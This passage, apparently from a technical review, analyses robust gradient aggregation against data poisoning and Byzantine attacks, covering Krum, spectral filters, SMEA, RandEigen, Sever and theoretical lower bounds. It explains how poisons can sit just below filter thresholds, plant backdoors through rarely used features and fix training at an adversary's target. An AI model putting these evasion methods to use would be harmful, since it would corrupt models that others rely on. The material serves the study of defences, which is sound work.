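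Allouah and colleagues later proved that a slight variant of Krum has κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), with no condition on the gradient's length. This bound still permits errors of more than two total standard deviations, and an attacker can easily produce large errors. Suppose the 100 poisons in the example all equal (0.5, …, 0.5). They are closer to the centre than any honest vector is likely to be, so they have the lowest sums, and Krum outputs a poison. The error is 5, but the same poisons move the mean by only 0.05.

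Nearest neighbour mixing reduces this problem. It replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, itself included, and then applies Krum, a median or another rule to the averages. Mixing changes the rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which shrinks as the fraction of poisons falls. For the geometric median with one poison in 1,000, the error bound falls from 2.0 to 0.20 total standard deviations. Mixing takes time of order n²d.

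### Searching for directions with too much variance

In 1975, John Tukey proposed a high-dimensional median whose error does not grow with √d, but computing it takes time exponential in d, as *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) recounts. In 2016, two groups, one led by Ilias Diakonikolas and the other consisting of Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published the first polynomial-time methods whose error depends little or not at all on the dimension.

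These methods use the fact that poisoned vectors can't move the mean far in any direction without increasing the variance in that direction. If a fraction ε of the vectors moves the mean by a distance s, those vectors must lie s/ε from the mean on average. They add about ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. A shift larger than σ√ε therefore adds more than σ², the largest variance that the unpoisoned vectors have in any direction.

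The spectral filter turns this into an algorithm:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is below a threshold, output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove vectors that lie far from the mean in this direction, and return to step 1.

In the example, the poisons raise the variance along the diagonal from 1 to about 2. They lie at 10 along the diagonal, while hardly any honest vector lies beyond 4, so one round of filtering can remove all the poisons, but only if the variance threshold is below 2. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds between about 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance. With a threshold of 9, the adversary could place the poisons up to 28 standard deviations out and move the mean by 0.28 without triggering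 the filter.

The filter's error is of order σ√ε, plus a sampling error of order σ√(d/n) that would exist even without an attack. If the honest vectors have Gaussian-like tails and a known covariance, the first term improves to ε√(log(1/ε)). Tukey's median reaches ε, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can match it.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, compare the filter with the coordinate-wise rules. Their bounds hold for all parameter values that training may reach, but the assumptions about the tails differ by rule. The gradient errors for n workers with b examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

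| Rule | Error from bad workers | Other error |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√b | d/√(bn) + √d/b |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | εd/√b | d/√(bn) |
| Spectral filter | √ε/√b | √d/√(bn) |
| Lower bound for any rule | ε/√b | √d/√(bn) |

The filter has a smaller error from bad workers than the median once d exceeds 1/ε. With 1% bad workers, the threshold is 100 parameters, which practically every neural network exceeds. The theorem for the filter holds with up to a quarter of the workers bad, whatever the dimension.

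*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of samples the filter requires and raised the fraction of bad inputs it tolerates. The main obstacle was speed. An adversary can place poisons in d perpendicular directions and force the filter to run d rounds, which can take time of order nd². In 2018, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* cut the running time to about nd/ε⁶, where ε is the fraction of poisons. This is nearly linear in the size of the input, but the factor 1/ε⁶ is a trillion when 1% of the inputs are poisons.

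Dong and colleagues removed that factor in 2019. Their method scores each vector by its distance from the mean in all directions at once, with far more weight on directions of high variance. This lets it handle several groups of poisoned vectors in the same round. The error remains of order σ√ε, and the running time is nd up to logarithmic factors.

### Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging

The filter's theorems leave the constants open. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), from the *Trilemma* paper, has an explicit bound and needs no threshold. It goes through every possible set of n − f vectors, finds the largest variance that each set has in any direction, and outputs the mean of the set for which this number is smallest. It works for any f below n/2 and satisfies the stricter criterion with

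κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

The proof uses the fact from the previous section that removing a fraction ξ of a set moves its mean by at most σ√ξ/(1 − ξ). With n = 1,000 and f = 1, the honest set and the chosen set each have 999 vectors and share at least 998. The honest set was one of the candidates, so the chosen set's largest variance can't exceed the honest set's. Removing one vector in 999 moves either mean by at most 0.032 standard deviations. Both means therefore lie within that distance of the mean of the shared vectors, and within 0.063 standard deviations of each other.

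SMEA is far too slow for most uses. With one poisoned example in 1,000, there are 1,000 sets to check, but with ten there are about 2.6 × 10²³. Allouah and colleagues also count on the order of d³ operations for each set. When there are fewer vectors than parameters, working with the vectors' inner products avoids the d³ operations, but the number of sets stays the same.

### A filter in quasi-linear time

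Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen, a filter for neural networks. It first projects all gradients at random onto a much smaller space, which roughly preserves the distances between them. With their settings, a network of 260,000 parameters needs roughly 1,250 dimensions. RandEigen then finds the direction of largest variance by power iteration, which is fast but approximate. Next, it removes gradients at random, with a higher probability for those farther from the mean in that direction. It repeats these two steps until the largest variance stops changing, too few gradients remain or it reaches a set number of rounds. It outputs the mean of the remaining gradients in their original, unprojected form.

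RandEigen's running time is nd up to logarithmic factors. The 2019 method of Dong and colleagues already combined this speed with an error bound that doesn't grow with the dimension, although Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first aggregator to do so. Unlike the earlier method, RandEigen doesn't require the user to know the honest variance to set a threshold. The user must still supply the fraction of poisons, which the theory limits to 1/12.

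The bound on the expected error doesn't depend on d, but it is very loose. It equals √20 · (2/ε + 2) standard deviations in the direction of largest variance. That is 116 standard deviations for ε = 1/12 and about 8,950 for one poison in 1,000. The bound gets worse as poisons become rarer, presumably because of the proof technique and not the algorithm. The trimmed mean's guarantee for one poison in 1,000 is 0.078√d in the same units, so RandEigen's bound is better only for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

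RandEigen is much faster than earlier filters. On a network with about 260,000 parameters and 100 clients, it took 2.5 seconds per training step, compared with 38 seconds for an earlier filter and less than 0.01 seconds for the plain mean. The earlier filter could run only by splitting the gradients into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and treating each block separately. This brings back the original problem, because errors add up across blocks just as they do across single coordinates. With 263 blocks, the total error can be 16 times that of one block, and attacks can exploit this.

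All these rules also need a separate gradient for each input, while ordinary training needs only the sum. Storing 1,000 separate gradients for a model with a billion parameters takes four terabytes at four bytes per number.

### One poison in a thousand

The table gives the guarantees for n = 1,000 and f = 1. The total standard deviation combines all coordinates, while the directional one is measured along the direction in which the honest gradients vary most.

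| Rule | Largest error the theorem allows | Running time, without logarithms | Bad inputs tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.0 total | nd | under 1/2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.078 total | nd | under 1/2 |
| Geometric median | 2.0 total | nd + d/δ² | under 1/2 |
| Krum (variant) | 2.5 total | n²d | under 1/2 |
| Geometric median after mixing | 0.20 total | n²d | under 1/2 |
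| Fast spectral filter | 0.032 directional, times an unstated constant | nd | a constant fraction |
| SMEA | 0.063 directional | number of sets × d³ | under 1/2 |
| RandEigen | 8,950 directional, on average | nd | under 1/12 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.032 | – | – |

The lower bound of 0.032 is the square root of 1/998, almost exactly the sampling noise of the mean in one direction, which is 1/√1,000 of a standard deviation. SMEA's guarantee is twice that. In a single step, the best guarantees therefore limit the damage to about the size of the error from drawing a random batch.

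Over many steps, sampling noise mostly cancels because it points in a new direction each time. After 10,000 steps it adds up to only 100 times its size in one step, or 3.2 standard deviations. An adversary, however, can push in the same direction at every step. If each batch contains one poison that causes a shift of 0.032 standard deviations, the shifts add up to about 320 standard deviations unless something in training counteracts them.

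### Batches smaller than the number of parameters

Theorems about the true mean usually assume many more examples than parameters. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) puts the required sample size at order d/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. For a million parameters and 1% poisons, this is about ten billion examples. With fewer, even the mean of the honest examples differs from the true mean by more than the theorem's error bound.

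SMEA's bound holds for any batch size, but it is measured in standard deviations within the batch, which can be much larger than the true ones when the batch is small. Suppose a batch has 999 honest gradients with a million independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their total variance is about a million, but 999 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 998 perpendicular directions, so the variance within the batch must be at least about 1,000 in some direction. The true variance is 1 in every direction. SMEA's bound of 0.063 standard deviations within the batch therefore equals at least 2.0 true standard deviations, and the lower bound of 0.032 equals at least 1.0.

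A poison of (1, …, 1) moves the plain mean of such a batch by 1.0 along the diagonal. No guarantee of this type can promise a smaller shift, because the poison looks like the other vectors. Like every honest gradient, it lies 1,000 standard deviations out along its own direction. The problem is smaller if honest gradients vary mainly in a few directions, since 1,000 examples may then be enough to estimate how much variance is normal.

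In one step, this shift of 1.0 is hard to notice, because the sampling noise of the mean over all million coordinates has a length of about 32. But the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the same shift recurs in every batch and nothing counteracts it, the total shift matches the accumulated noise of all the coordinates after 1,000 steps.

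## What the theorems promise for a whole training run

When a poison pushes the parameters away from the honest optimum, the honest gradients pull them back, and in many models this pull grows with the distance. The running totals in the previous section do not include this pull. If it is strong enough, the parameters stop at a limited distance from the optimum, however long training lasts.

### A neighbourhood of the optimum

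Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the average loss on the honest examples is ½μ(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value and μ is the curvature. The honest gradient is then μ(θ − θ*). If the aggregator's output always lies within B of this gradient, and γμ is at most 1, one step changes the distance D between θ and θ* as follows:

new D ≤ (1 − γμ) · D + γB

The honest gradient removes a fraction γμ of the distance, and the adversary adds at most γB. The two effects cancel at D = B/μ. After t steps from a starting distance D₀,

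D ≤ (1 − γμ)ᵗ · D₀ + B/μ

The term with D₀ shrinks towards zero, but B/μ remains. An adversary who pushes as hard as possible in the same direction at every step will get the parameter a distance B/μ from the optimum. Robust training therefore converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

In the regression with three honest examples at (1, 2), μ is 1, so an aggregator with a gradient error of at most 0.1 keeps the final slope between 1.9 and 2.1. A lower learning rate doesn't narrow this range, because it reduces the effect of the error and the correction toward a slope of 2 by the same factor.

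The result depends heavily on the curvature μ. In the first section's clipping example, the honest gradients for one parameter were always zero, so μ was zero and the parameter moved by 100 over 100,000 steps. If μ had been only 0.001, the parameter would have levelled off at about 10.

At a distance of B/μ, the honest loss exceeds its minimum by ½μ(B/μ)² = B²/(2μ). Most guarantees for whole training runs also have the form of a squared gradient error divided by a curvature.

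### Gradient descent with a robust mean

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues applied this reasoning to models with many parameters. At each step, their algorithm replaces the mean gradient with a robust estimate, using the 2016 method of Lai, Rao and Vempala. The theorem assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex and smooth, meaning that its curvature lies between μ and L in every direction, with μ above zero.

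The theorem also allows the gradient error to grow with the distance D from the optimum, up to αD + β. In linear regression, for example, prediction errors are larger and more varied far from the optimum, so a robust mean of the gradients is less accurate there. If α is smaller than μ, the proof bounds the final distance by β/(μ − α). If α is larger, the error the adversary causes can grow faster with distance than the honest gradient, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

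For linear regression with d parameters, this limits the fraction of poisons to a constant times μ²/(L² log d). If L is ten times μ, the permitted fraction is a hundred times smaller than if L equals μ. In logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, a wrong prediction has a limited effect on the gradient, and the permitted fraction is a constant. With unlimited data and a fraction ε of poisons within these limits, the error in the parameters is of order √(ε log d).

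The proof uses each example in only one step, because the guarantee for the robust mean applies only when the examples being averaged haven't already influenced the parameters. Prasad and colleagues split the data this way for convenience and think a more complex proof could probably avoid it. In theory, the splitting does little harm, because the distance shrinks exponentially and few steps are needed.

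In a test of robust gradient descent on linear regression, there were 1,000 examples per parameter, and 10% of the examples were poisons with very large inputs and labels of zero. The error of ordinary least squares grew with the number of parameters, while the error of robust gradient descent stayed close to 0.1, roughly what an optimal method would achieve. With too many poisons, training never left its starting point.

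Without a minimum curvature, a small gradient error no longer guarantees that the parameters end up near the optimum. If the loss is convex, however, the excess loss (the amount above the minimum) is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the optimum, so it stays limited if training confines the parameters to a bounded region. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves a related result for losses whose gradients have a robust mean at every parameter value, but notes that the bound may not be optimal.

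### Filtering after training

Running a spectral filter at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, instead run it only after ordinary training has finished:

1. Train the model on all remaining examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the mean gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by the square of its component in that direction.
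4. If the sum of the scores is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise, choose a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

The poison (21, −106) from the first section shows why this can work. Ordinary training on it and the three honest examples ends at a slope of −5, where each honest gradient is −7 and the poison's is 21. The mean gradient is zero, so the scores are the squared gradients, 49 for each honest example and 441 for the poison. Any cutoff removes the poison, but in one case out of nine the cutoff falls below 49 and removes the honest examples too. Otherwise, the next round of training gives a slope of 2.

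A few poisoned examples can keep a model far from the honest optimum only if their gradients are large enough to cancel those of many honest examples, and gradients that large raise the variance.

The theorem assumes that honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every parameter value the model may take. With probability at least 9/10, the true gradient at the final parameters has length at most of order σ√ε, plus any imprecision in the training. This holds for non-convex losses too, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. For convex losses on a region of radius r, the bound on the excess loss is of order σ√ε · r. If the curvature is at least μ, this bound improves to order εσ²/μ.

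The theorems can require a very large number of examples. For linear regression, the number is of order d⁵/ε², which is 10¹⁴ for d = 100 parameters and a poisoned fraction ε of 1%, ignoring constants. For logistic regression, order d/ε examples are enough, but the excess loss is then of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.3 when 1% of the examples are poisoned.

In practice, far fewer examples were enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each, and its error rate was 3% on clean data. When they added 1% poisoned examples in 96 different ways, the worst error with Sever was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other ways of removing outliers. The version of Sever they tested removes a fixed share of the examples in each of two rounds, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

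With 3% poisons, the error rose to 13.5% under the worst attack. The model classified some of the poisons correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter couldn't detect them. After the filter removed other poisons and the model changed, the hidden ones had large gradients. A third round of filtering lowered the error to 7.4% or less in all six attacks that had caused trouble.

### The lowest average loss that any method can guarantee

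Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) determined how well any training method based on gradients can do, up to constant factors. In their setting, poisons can fill the entire dataset of some workers and part of the dataset of the others. The smallest excess loss that a method can guarantee is of order

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of workers, and f is the number whose data are entirely poisoned.
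- m is the number of examples that each worker holds, and b is the number of poisons among them at the other n − f workers.
- ζ² (zeta squared) measures heterogeneity. It limits the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the mean gradient of all honest workers.
- σ² limits the average squared distance between the gradient of a single honest example and the mean gradient of the worker that holds it.
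- μ links the gradient to the loss. The squared length of the honest gradient must be at least 2μ times the excess loss.

The condition on μ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. It rules out points where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum. Strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones satisfy it. The loss must also be smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move.

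Ordinary training on a single dataset corresponds to n = 1 and f = 0. Only the term (b/m) · (σ²/μ) remains, so the excess loss is proportional to the fraction of poisons. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but σ² grows with it because σ² is the sum of the variances of all coordinates.

As before, the proof that no method can do better compares two cases with identical data, but here each case is a whole training run. Suppose the loss for an example x is ½(θ − x)², so μ is 1, and the dataset has 99 examples at 0 and one at 10. In the first run, the 10 is poisoned, and the best value of θ is 0. In the second, the 10 is honest and one of the zeros is poisoned, so the best value is the mean of the other 99 examples, 0.101. The variance of the honest examples is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, so both runs satisfy the assumptions with σ² = 1. Because the training program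 receives the same data in both runs, it can't determine which best value applies. The choice of θ that minimizes the larger of the two excess losses is the midpoint, 0.0505, which has an excess loss of 0.0013 in both runs.

For the same values of b, m, σ² and μ, the theorem for gradient descent with a trimmed mean guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.062. This is almost 50 times the lower limit, but both are of order b/m, and "optimal" in these theorems means optimal up to such factors.

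The same argument applies to heterogeneity, with whole workers in place of single examples. For a fixed share of poisoned data, concentrating the poisons in a few workers does more harm than spreading them evenly when ζ² is larger than σ². These limits apply to adversaries who can choose any data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that plain averaging can beat robust rules on heterogeneous data when adversaries can only change labels.

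Both runs need only unusual training examples, so the limit holds even for data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a method built to withstand Byzantine attacks matches this limit up to a constant factor. So if a trainer expects only data poisoning, a more specialised defence can improve the guaranteed average loss by at most a constant factor.

The match is less complete for training time. To get within a small amount τ of the best achievable loss, with b = 0, any method needs on the order of

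((1 + f)/n) · σ²/(μτ) + (L/μ) · log(Q₀/τ)

steps, where Q₀ is the excess loss at the start. The Byzantine-robust method needs L/μ times as many for the part with σ², which is a large factor if the loss curves much more in some directions than in others. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for the class of losses they study.

The theorem limits only the average loss on honest data, so an adversary can still plant a backdoor. Suppose a trigger feature is zero in every honest example, as in the first section's example of clipping. That feature's weight then has no effect on the honest loss, so the PL inequality can hold and the excess loss can be zero whatever value the adversary gives the weight. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave such targeted attacks to future work. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might reach its goal without shifting any single update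 by much.

### Why momentum helps workers but not single examples

The method that matches the limit under Byzantine attack combines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · new gradient

where β is between 0 and 1. Chance differences between successive gradients partly cancel in this average, so honest workers' messages resemble each other more, and an adversary has less spread to hide in. By the recursion in the proof, the average squared difference between the messages settles at no more than ζ² + (1 − β)σ². At β = 0.99, only 1% of σ² remains. The method moves β towards 1 as the learning rate falls, so the contribution of σ² eventually vanishes. Momentum can't reduce ζ², because systematic differences between workers don't cancel over time.

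If each "worker" is a single training example, it sends the gradient of the same example every time, so there is no chance variation to average out, and every difference between examples counts as heterogeneity. Keeping a separate running average for each of a million examples would also take four petabytes of storage for a model with a billion parameters.

Most training programs use momentum, but they usually apply it after combining the gradients, so it smooths the sequence of updates without reducing the spread among the gradients the aggregator receives. A trainer could split the data into groups and keep one running average per group, but a single poisoned example would contaminate the average for its whole group.

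Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In federated learning, a server trains a model on data that stay on many users' devices, called clients. The server contacts each client too rarely for a running average to be practical, and without one, the paper's guarantee contains an error proportional to σ² that further training doesn't remove.

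### Random batches and the trimming level

The theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues for partly poisoned datasets assumes that every step uses the gradients of all examples, but large models train on small random batches. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, a batch of 100 contains no poison 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is right for the average batch, which contains one poison, but it loses its guarantee in more than a quarter of steps.

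The theorem of Allouah and colleagues requires that no batch in the entire run exceed the trimming level. They prove that this holds for T steps with probability at least p if

s · D(k/s, q) ≥ ln(T/(1 − p))

Here s is the batch size, k is the number of bad inputs the aggregator can withstand, and q is the fraction of poisons in the dataset, which must be below k/s. D(a, q) = a·ln(a/q) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)) measures how surprising an observed fraction a would be if the true fraction were q. The table applies this formula to 1% poisons, 10,000 steps and 99% confidence.

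| Batch size | Poisons in an average batch | Trimming level required | Share dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 157 | 1.6% |

The formula slightly overestimates the trimming level needed. An exact calculation gives eight for batches of 100, which is still eight times the average number of poisons per batch. The squared error in the guarantee grows with the trimming level, so with small batches it is several times larger than the share of poisons in the dataset suggests. The aggregator also discards many honest values in batches that contain no poison.

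The problem remains when poisons are rarer. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned, 99% of batches of 100 contain no poisons, and almost all the others contain exactly one. But over 10,000 steps, there is a 39% chance that at least one batch contains two or more. To be 99% confident of covering every batch, the aggregator has to drop two values at each end. The guarantee is then the same as if 2% of examples were poisoned, which is 200 times the true share.

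Allouah and colleagues observed a similar threshold when they trained a network to recognise handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine. Training failed if the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, even though they set the aggregator to withstand as many Byzantine clients as possible.

The requirement that no batch exceed the limit makes more sense for Byzantine attacks than for data poisoning. A Byzantine attacker can send a vector of any length, so one batch above the limit may be enough to ruin the model. With data poisoning, one such batch may do little harm. If no gradient is longer than C, the batch moves the parameters by at most γC, and later steps can undo part of the shift.

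### Greater sensitivity to a single honest example

*Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the loss on new data using uniform stability, which here means the largest change in expected loss that replacing one honest example can cause while the adversary is present. The average gap between training loss and loss on new data can't exceed this amount.

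Their main results concern SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance. The loss is convex and smooth, no gradient is longer than C, and training takes T steps with a learning rate γ of at most 1/L. Each worker holds m examples. Under data poisoning, the change in loss is at most

2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + f/(n − f))

The part with m would be there without an attack, so poisons add a term of order f/(n − f). Boudou and colleagues constructed losses and datasets for which the instability really is of this order. Under Byzantine attack, the added term is instead

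2√(f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

This upper bound is of order √(f/(n − 2f)) as long as f isn't too close to n/2. The theorems don't show that an attack can always reach it.

If each worker holds one example, the bound for poisoning becomes 2γC²T · (f + 1)/(n − f). This is f + 1 times the bound for changing one of n − f examples without an attack. With one poisoned example among 1,000, the factor multiplying 2γC²T is 0.002, compared with 0.001 without an attack and 0.064 under Byzantine attack. For C = 1, a learning rate γ of 0.01 and T = 10,000 steps, the loss then changes by at most 0.4 under poisoning and 13 under Byzantine attack. If the loss also has curvature of at least μ, 2C²/μ replaces 2γC²T and the bounds stop growing with the number of steps.

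The extra sensitivity arises because changing one honest example can change which gradients the aggregator selects. Suppose five gradients are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.1, and SMEA has to withstand one bad input. It averages the four gradients with the smallest variance, so it drops −1 and outputs 0.275. If the honest 0.1 changes to −0.1, SMEA drops 1 instead and outputs −0.275. The same change moves the plain mean only from 0.02 to −0.02.

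With plain averaging and a convex, smooth loss, a gradient step on the same data never moves the parameters of two training runs farther apart. SMEA can move them farther apart because it may select different gradients in the two runs. Up to f gradients in each selection may be missing from the other, so the updates can differ by about 2γC · f/(n − f). If the selections keep differing, the gap widens at every step. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean can also move the parameters farther apart. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether any robust aggregator can always prevent this.

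A Byzantine attacker can do more because it can send unrelated vectors in the two runs and adapt them to what it observes. To test how much this matters, Boudou and colleagues ran five steps of gradient descent with 15 workers, one example per worker and a linear loss. They varied the number of bad workers from one to seven. Their Byzantine attack copied the poisoning attack in the first step, then pushed further in the resulting direction, keeping its values just moderate enough that SMEA still selected them.

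The measured instability was close to the theoretical limit under poisoning but much higher under Byzantine attack, where it grew with the number of bad workers. Because of how the data was constructed, the gap between training loss and loss on new data differed in the same way. The test shows that a Byzantine attack can do more harm than the matching poisoning attack, but it covers only one hand-built case and does not measure how often this happens with real data.

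These findings are compatible with those of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who found no difference in order between the two threats. In their main theorem, honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. Where Farhadkhani and colleagues consider partly poisoned datasets, they measure the loss on the training data.

For non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues also found a better bound under poisoning than under Byzantine attack, this time with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The bound improves as each worker holds more data, but this doesn't help if each worker is a single example. It also requires the learning rate to fall at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far.

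### Where neural networks violate the assumptions

Even a network with only two weights violates most of the assumptions. Suppose it multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the only unpoisoned example has input 1 and label 1. The loss is then ½(uv − 1)².

This loss isn't convex, because it is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1 but ½ at their midpoint, u = v = 0. The gradient at the midpoint is zero although the loss is above its minimum, so the PL inequality fails as well. The loss also isn't smooth over all parameter values, because its curvature in u is v², which has no upper limit. If there is a second honest example with input 1 and label −1, the two gradients for u differ by 2v, so the spread of the honest gradients also grows without limit as v grows.

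Confining the weights to a bounded region makes the limits on curvature and spread finite in this example, though they may be very large. Many networks still aren't smooth, because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so a tiny change in the parameters can change the gradient abruptly.

The theorems that don't need convexity or the PL inequality guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. In the two-weight network with the single example (1, 1), the gradient at u = v = 0.1 has a length of 0.14. An adversary who can shift the aggregated gradient by that much can hold the network there indefinitely. The loss at that point is 0.49, barely below the 0.5 of a network that always outputs zero.

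The constants in these theorems weaken the guarantee further. Suppose each client in the theorem of Allouah and colleagues is a single example, and the aggregator is a trimmed mean that drops the ten largest and ten smallest of 100 values. Even after unlimited training, the theorem allows a gradient about 29 times as long as the total standard deviation of the honest gradients.

The assumption of bounded spread can hold and still describe the gradients poorly. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real gradients often vary strongly in a few directions and little in all the others. Sever uses the same variance threshold for every direction, so the threshold has to be high enough for the few directions in which honest gradients vary strongly. Poisoned examples can then add nearly that much variance in any other direction without triggering the filter.

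## Theorems on the limits: model size, disagreement and scarce evidence

Robust aggregation works best when many honest examples produce the same update. That agreement weakens when the model has many parameters, honest sources disagree, or only a few examples cover a subject. Theorists have studied how much each condition helps an adversary.

### Why honest gradients cancel in large models

Hoang studied linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or the clipped mean. There are H honest examples, P poisoned examples and D parameters, and the adversary wants training to stop at a target vector α. With the geometric median, the adversary can make α a stationary point exactly when the sum of the honest examples' gradients at α, each rescaled to length 1, has length at most P.

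To see why, suppose all P poisoned examples have a gradient of zero at α. Moving a point a distance r away from zero adds Pr to its total distance from the poisoned gradients. It reduces the total distance from the honest gradients by at most r times the length of the sum of their unit vectors. If that length is at most P, zero is the geometric median and training stops.

In a model with one parameter and no label noise, this takes as many poisons as honest examples. At a slope of −5, the three honest examples from the first section all have gradient −7, so their unit vectors are all −1 and the adversary needs three poisons.

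With many parameters, the honest gradients cancel. In linear regression, each gradient is a multiple of the example's feature vector x, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another. If the features are Gaussian and the labels have no noise, each unit vector has an average component of only about 0.8/√D in the direction that would correct the model. The sum of all H unit vectors then has a length of about

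√(H + 0.64 · H²/D)

For a million honest examples and 10,000 parameters, this is about 8,000, so slightly more than 8,000 poisoned examples, or 0.8% of the dataset, can make any target chosen in advance a resting point.

These poisoned examples can look ordinary. An example's gradient at α is zero as long as the target model predicts its label exactly, so the adversary can draw features x from the same distribution as the honest ones and label each with αᵀx.

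An attack on the clipped mean needs more coordination. The gradients of the P poisoned examples must all oppose the sum of the clipped honest gradients, and they can cancel that sum if its length is at most P times the clipping limit.

### The conditions of the theorem

Hoang's theorem holds for any target under the following conditions:

- The honest feature vectors are independent and isotropic, which means that their distribution looks the same in every direction.
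- D is at least 1,024 and at least 169·H²/P².
- H is at least 6,272·D·ln D.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2/D, some set of P poisons makes the target a resting point. The result doesn't depend on how noisy the honest labels are.

With 100 honest examples per poisoned one, the second condition requires about 1.7 million parameters. The third then requires roughly 150 billion honest examples and thus 1.5 billion poisoned ones, more data than all but a few linear models have had.

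The large numbers come mostly from generous constants in the proof. For Gaussian features, the formula above puts the threshold near 0.64·H²/P², or about 6,400 parameters at the same ratio, as long as H is far above 10,000. The proof itself also covers smaller datasets if the model is larger. With a billion parameters, 1.5 billion honest examples and 15 million poisons are enough. In general, when H is below the third condition, the required number of poisons grows only in proportion to √(H ln D). (Hoang gives the constant as 728, but the proof yields about 1,030.)

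Assuming isotropy is a more serious restriction. If honest features vary mainly along 100 directions, the gradients of honest examples align about as much as they would in a model with 100 parameters. The average component is then 0.08, and the adversary needs at least 8% as many poisons as there are honest examples, however many parameters the model has. This protects only against targets that change the model's predictions on honest inputs. The adversary can still easily move parameters for features that rarely appear in honest data.

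The theorem also assumes that every step uses all the examples. In a random batch of 1,000 with 1% poisons, the sum of the 990 honest unit vectors has a length of about 31 even if they are all perpendicular, and ten poisons can't cancel that. For 1% poisons to prevent any change to the model, batches must contain at least about 10,000 examples.

### Does training end at the adversary's target?

Training would stay at a resting point if it reached one, but it may never do so. With the geometric median and noiseless labels, the honest optimum is also a resting point, because all H honest gradients are zero there and the P poisoned examples are too few to outweigh them. Hoang does not prove that training approaches the adversary's target rather than the honest optimum.

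If all parameters start at zero, poisons with ordinary features and a label of 0 have zero gradients at the starting point, which training always visits. In the example with a million honest examples and 10,000 parameters, about 8,100 such poisons would stop training before its first step. A program that only approximates the geometric median might still drift away from the starting point.

For the clipped mean, the theorem has the stronger consequence that an adversary can decide where training ends in linear and logistic regression, although no example ever exceeds its limit in any step. Clipping an example's gradient in linear regression is equivalent to replacing its squared loss with Huber's loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The average of these losses is still convex, so any resting point is a minimum. The same argument works for logistic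 regression. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate will reach a minimum, and the adversary's target is the only minimum if the honest examples that are not clipped there have features spanning all D dimensions.

### Experiments with fewer parameters

Hoang's experiments used the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which the theorem doesn't cover. The main experiments had 5,000 honest examples with Gaussian features, and the true weight of the i-th feature was 1/√i. The model used only the first d features, with d up to 5,000 for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. At every step, the poisoned examples' gradient was 1,000 times the true parameters minus the current ones, so a step against it would move the model away from the true parameters.

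The error first fell as d grew, then rose until the model was worse than an untrained one. The best value of d fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. Two poisoned examples among 5,002 badly damaged linear regression with the trimmed mean. The median was more robust, but poisoning less than 1% of the examples badly damaged logistic regression with 1,000 features. Hoang found similar U-shaped curves for simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images, where even one poisoned example per batch of 1,000 ruined the larger models.

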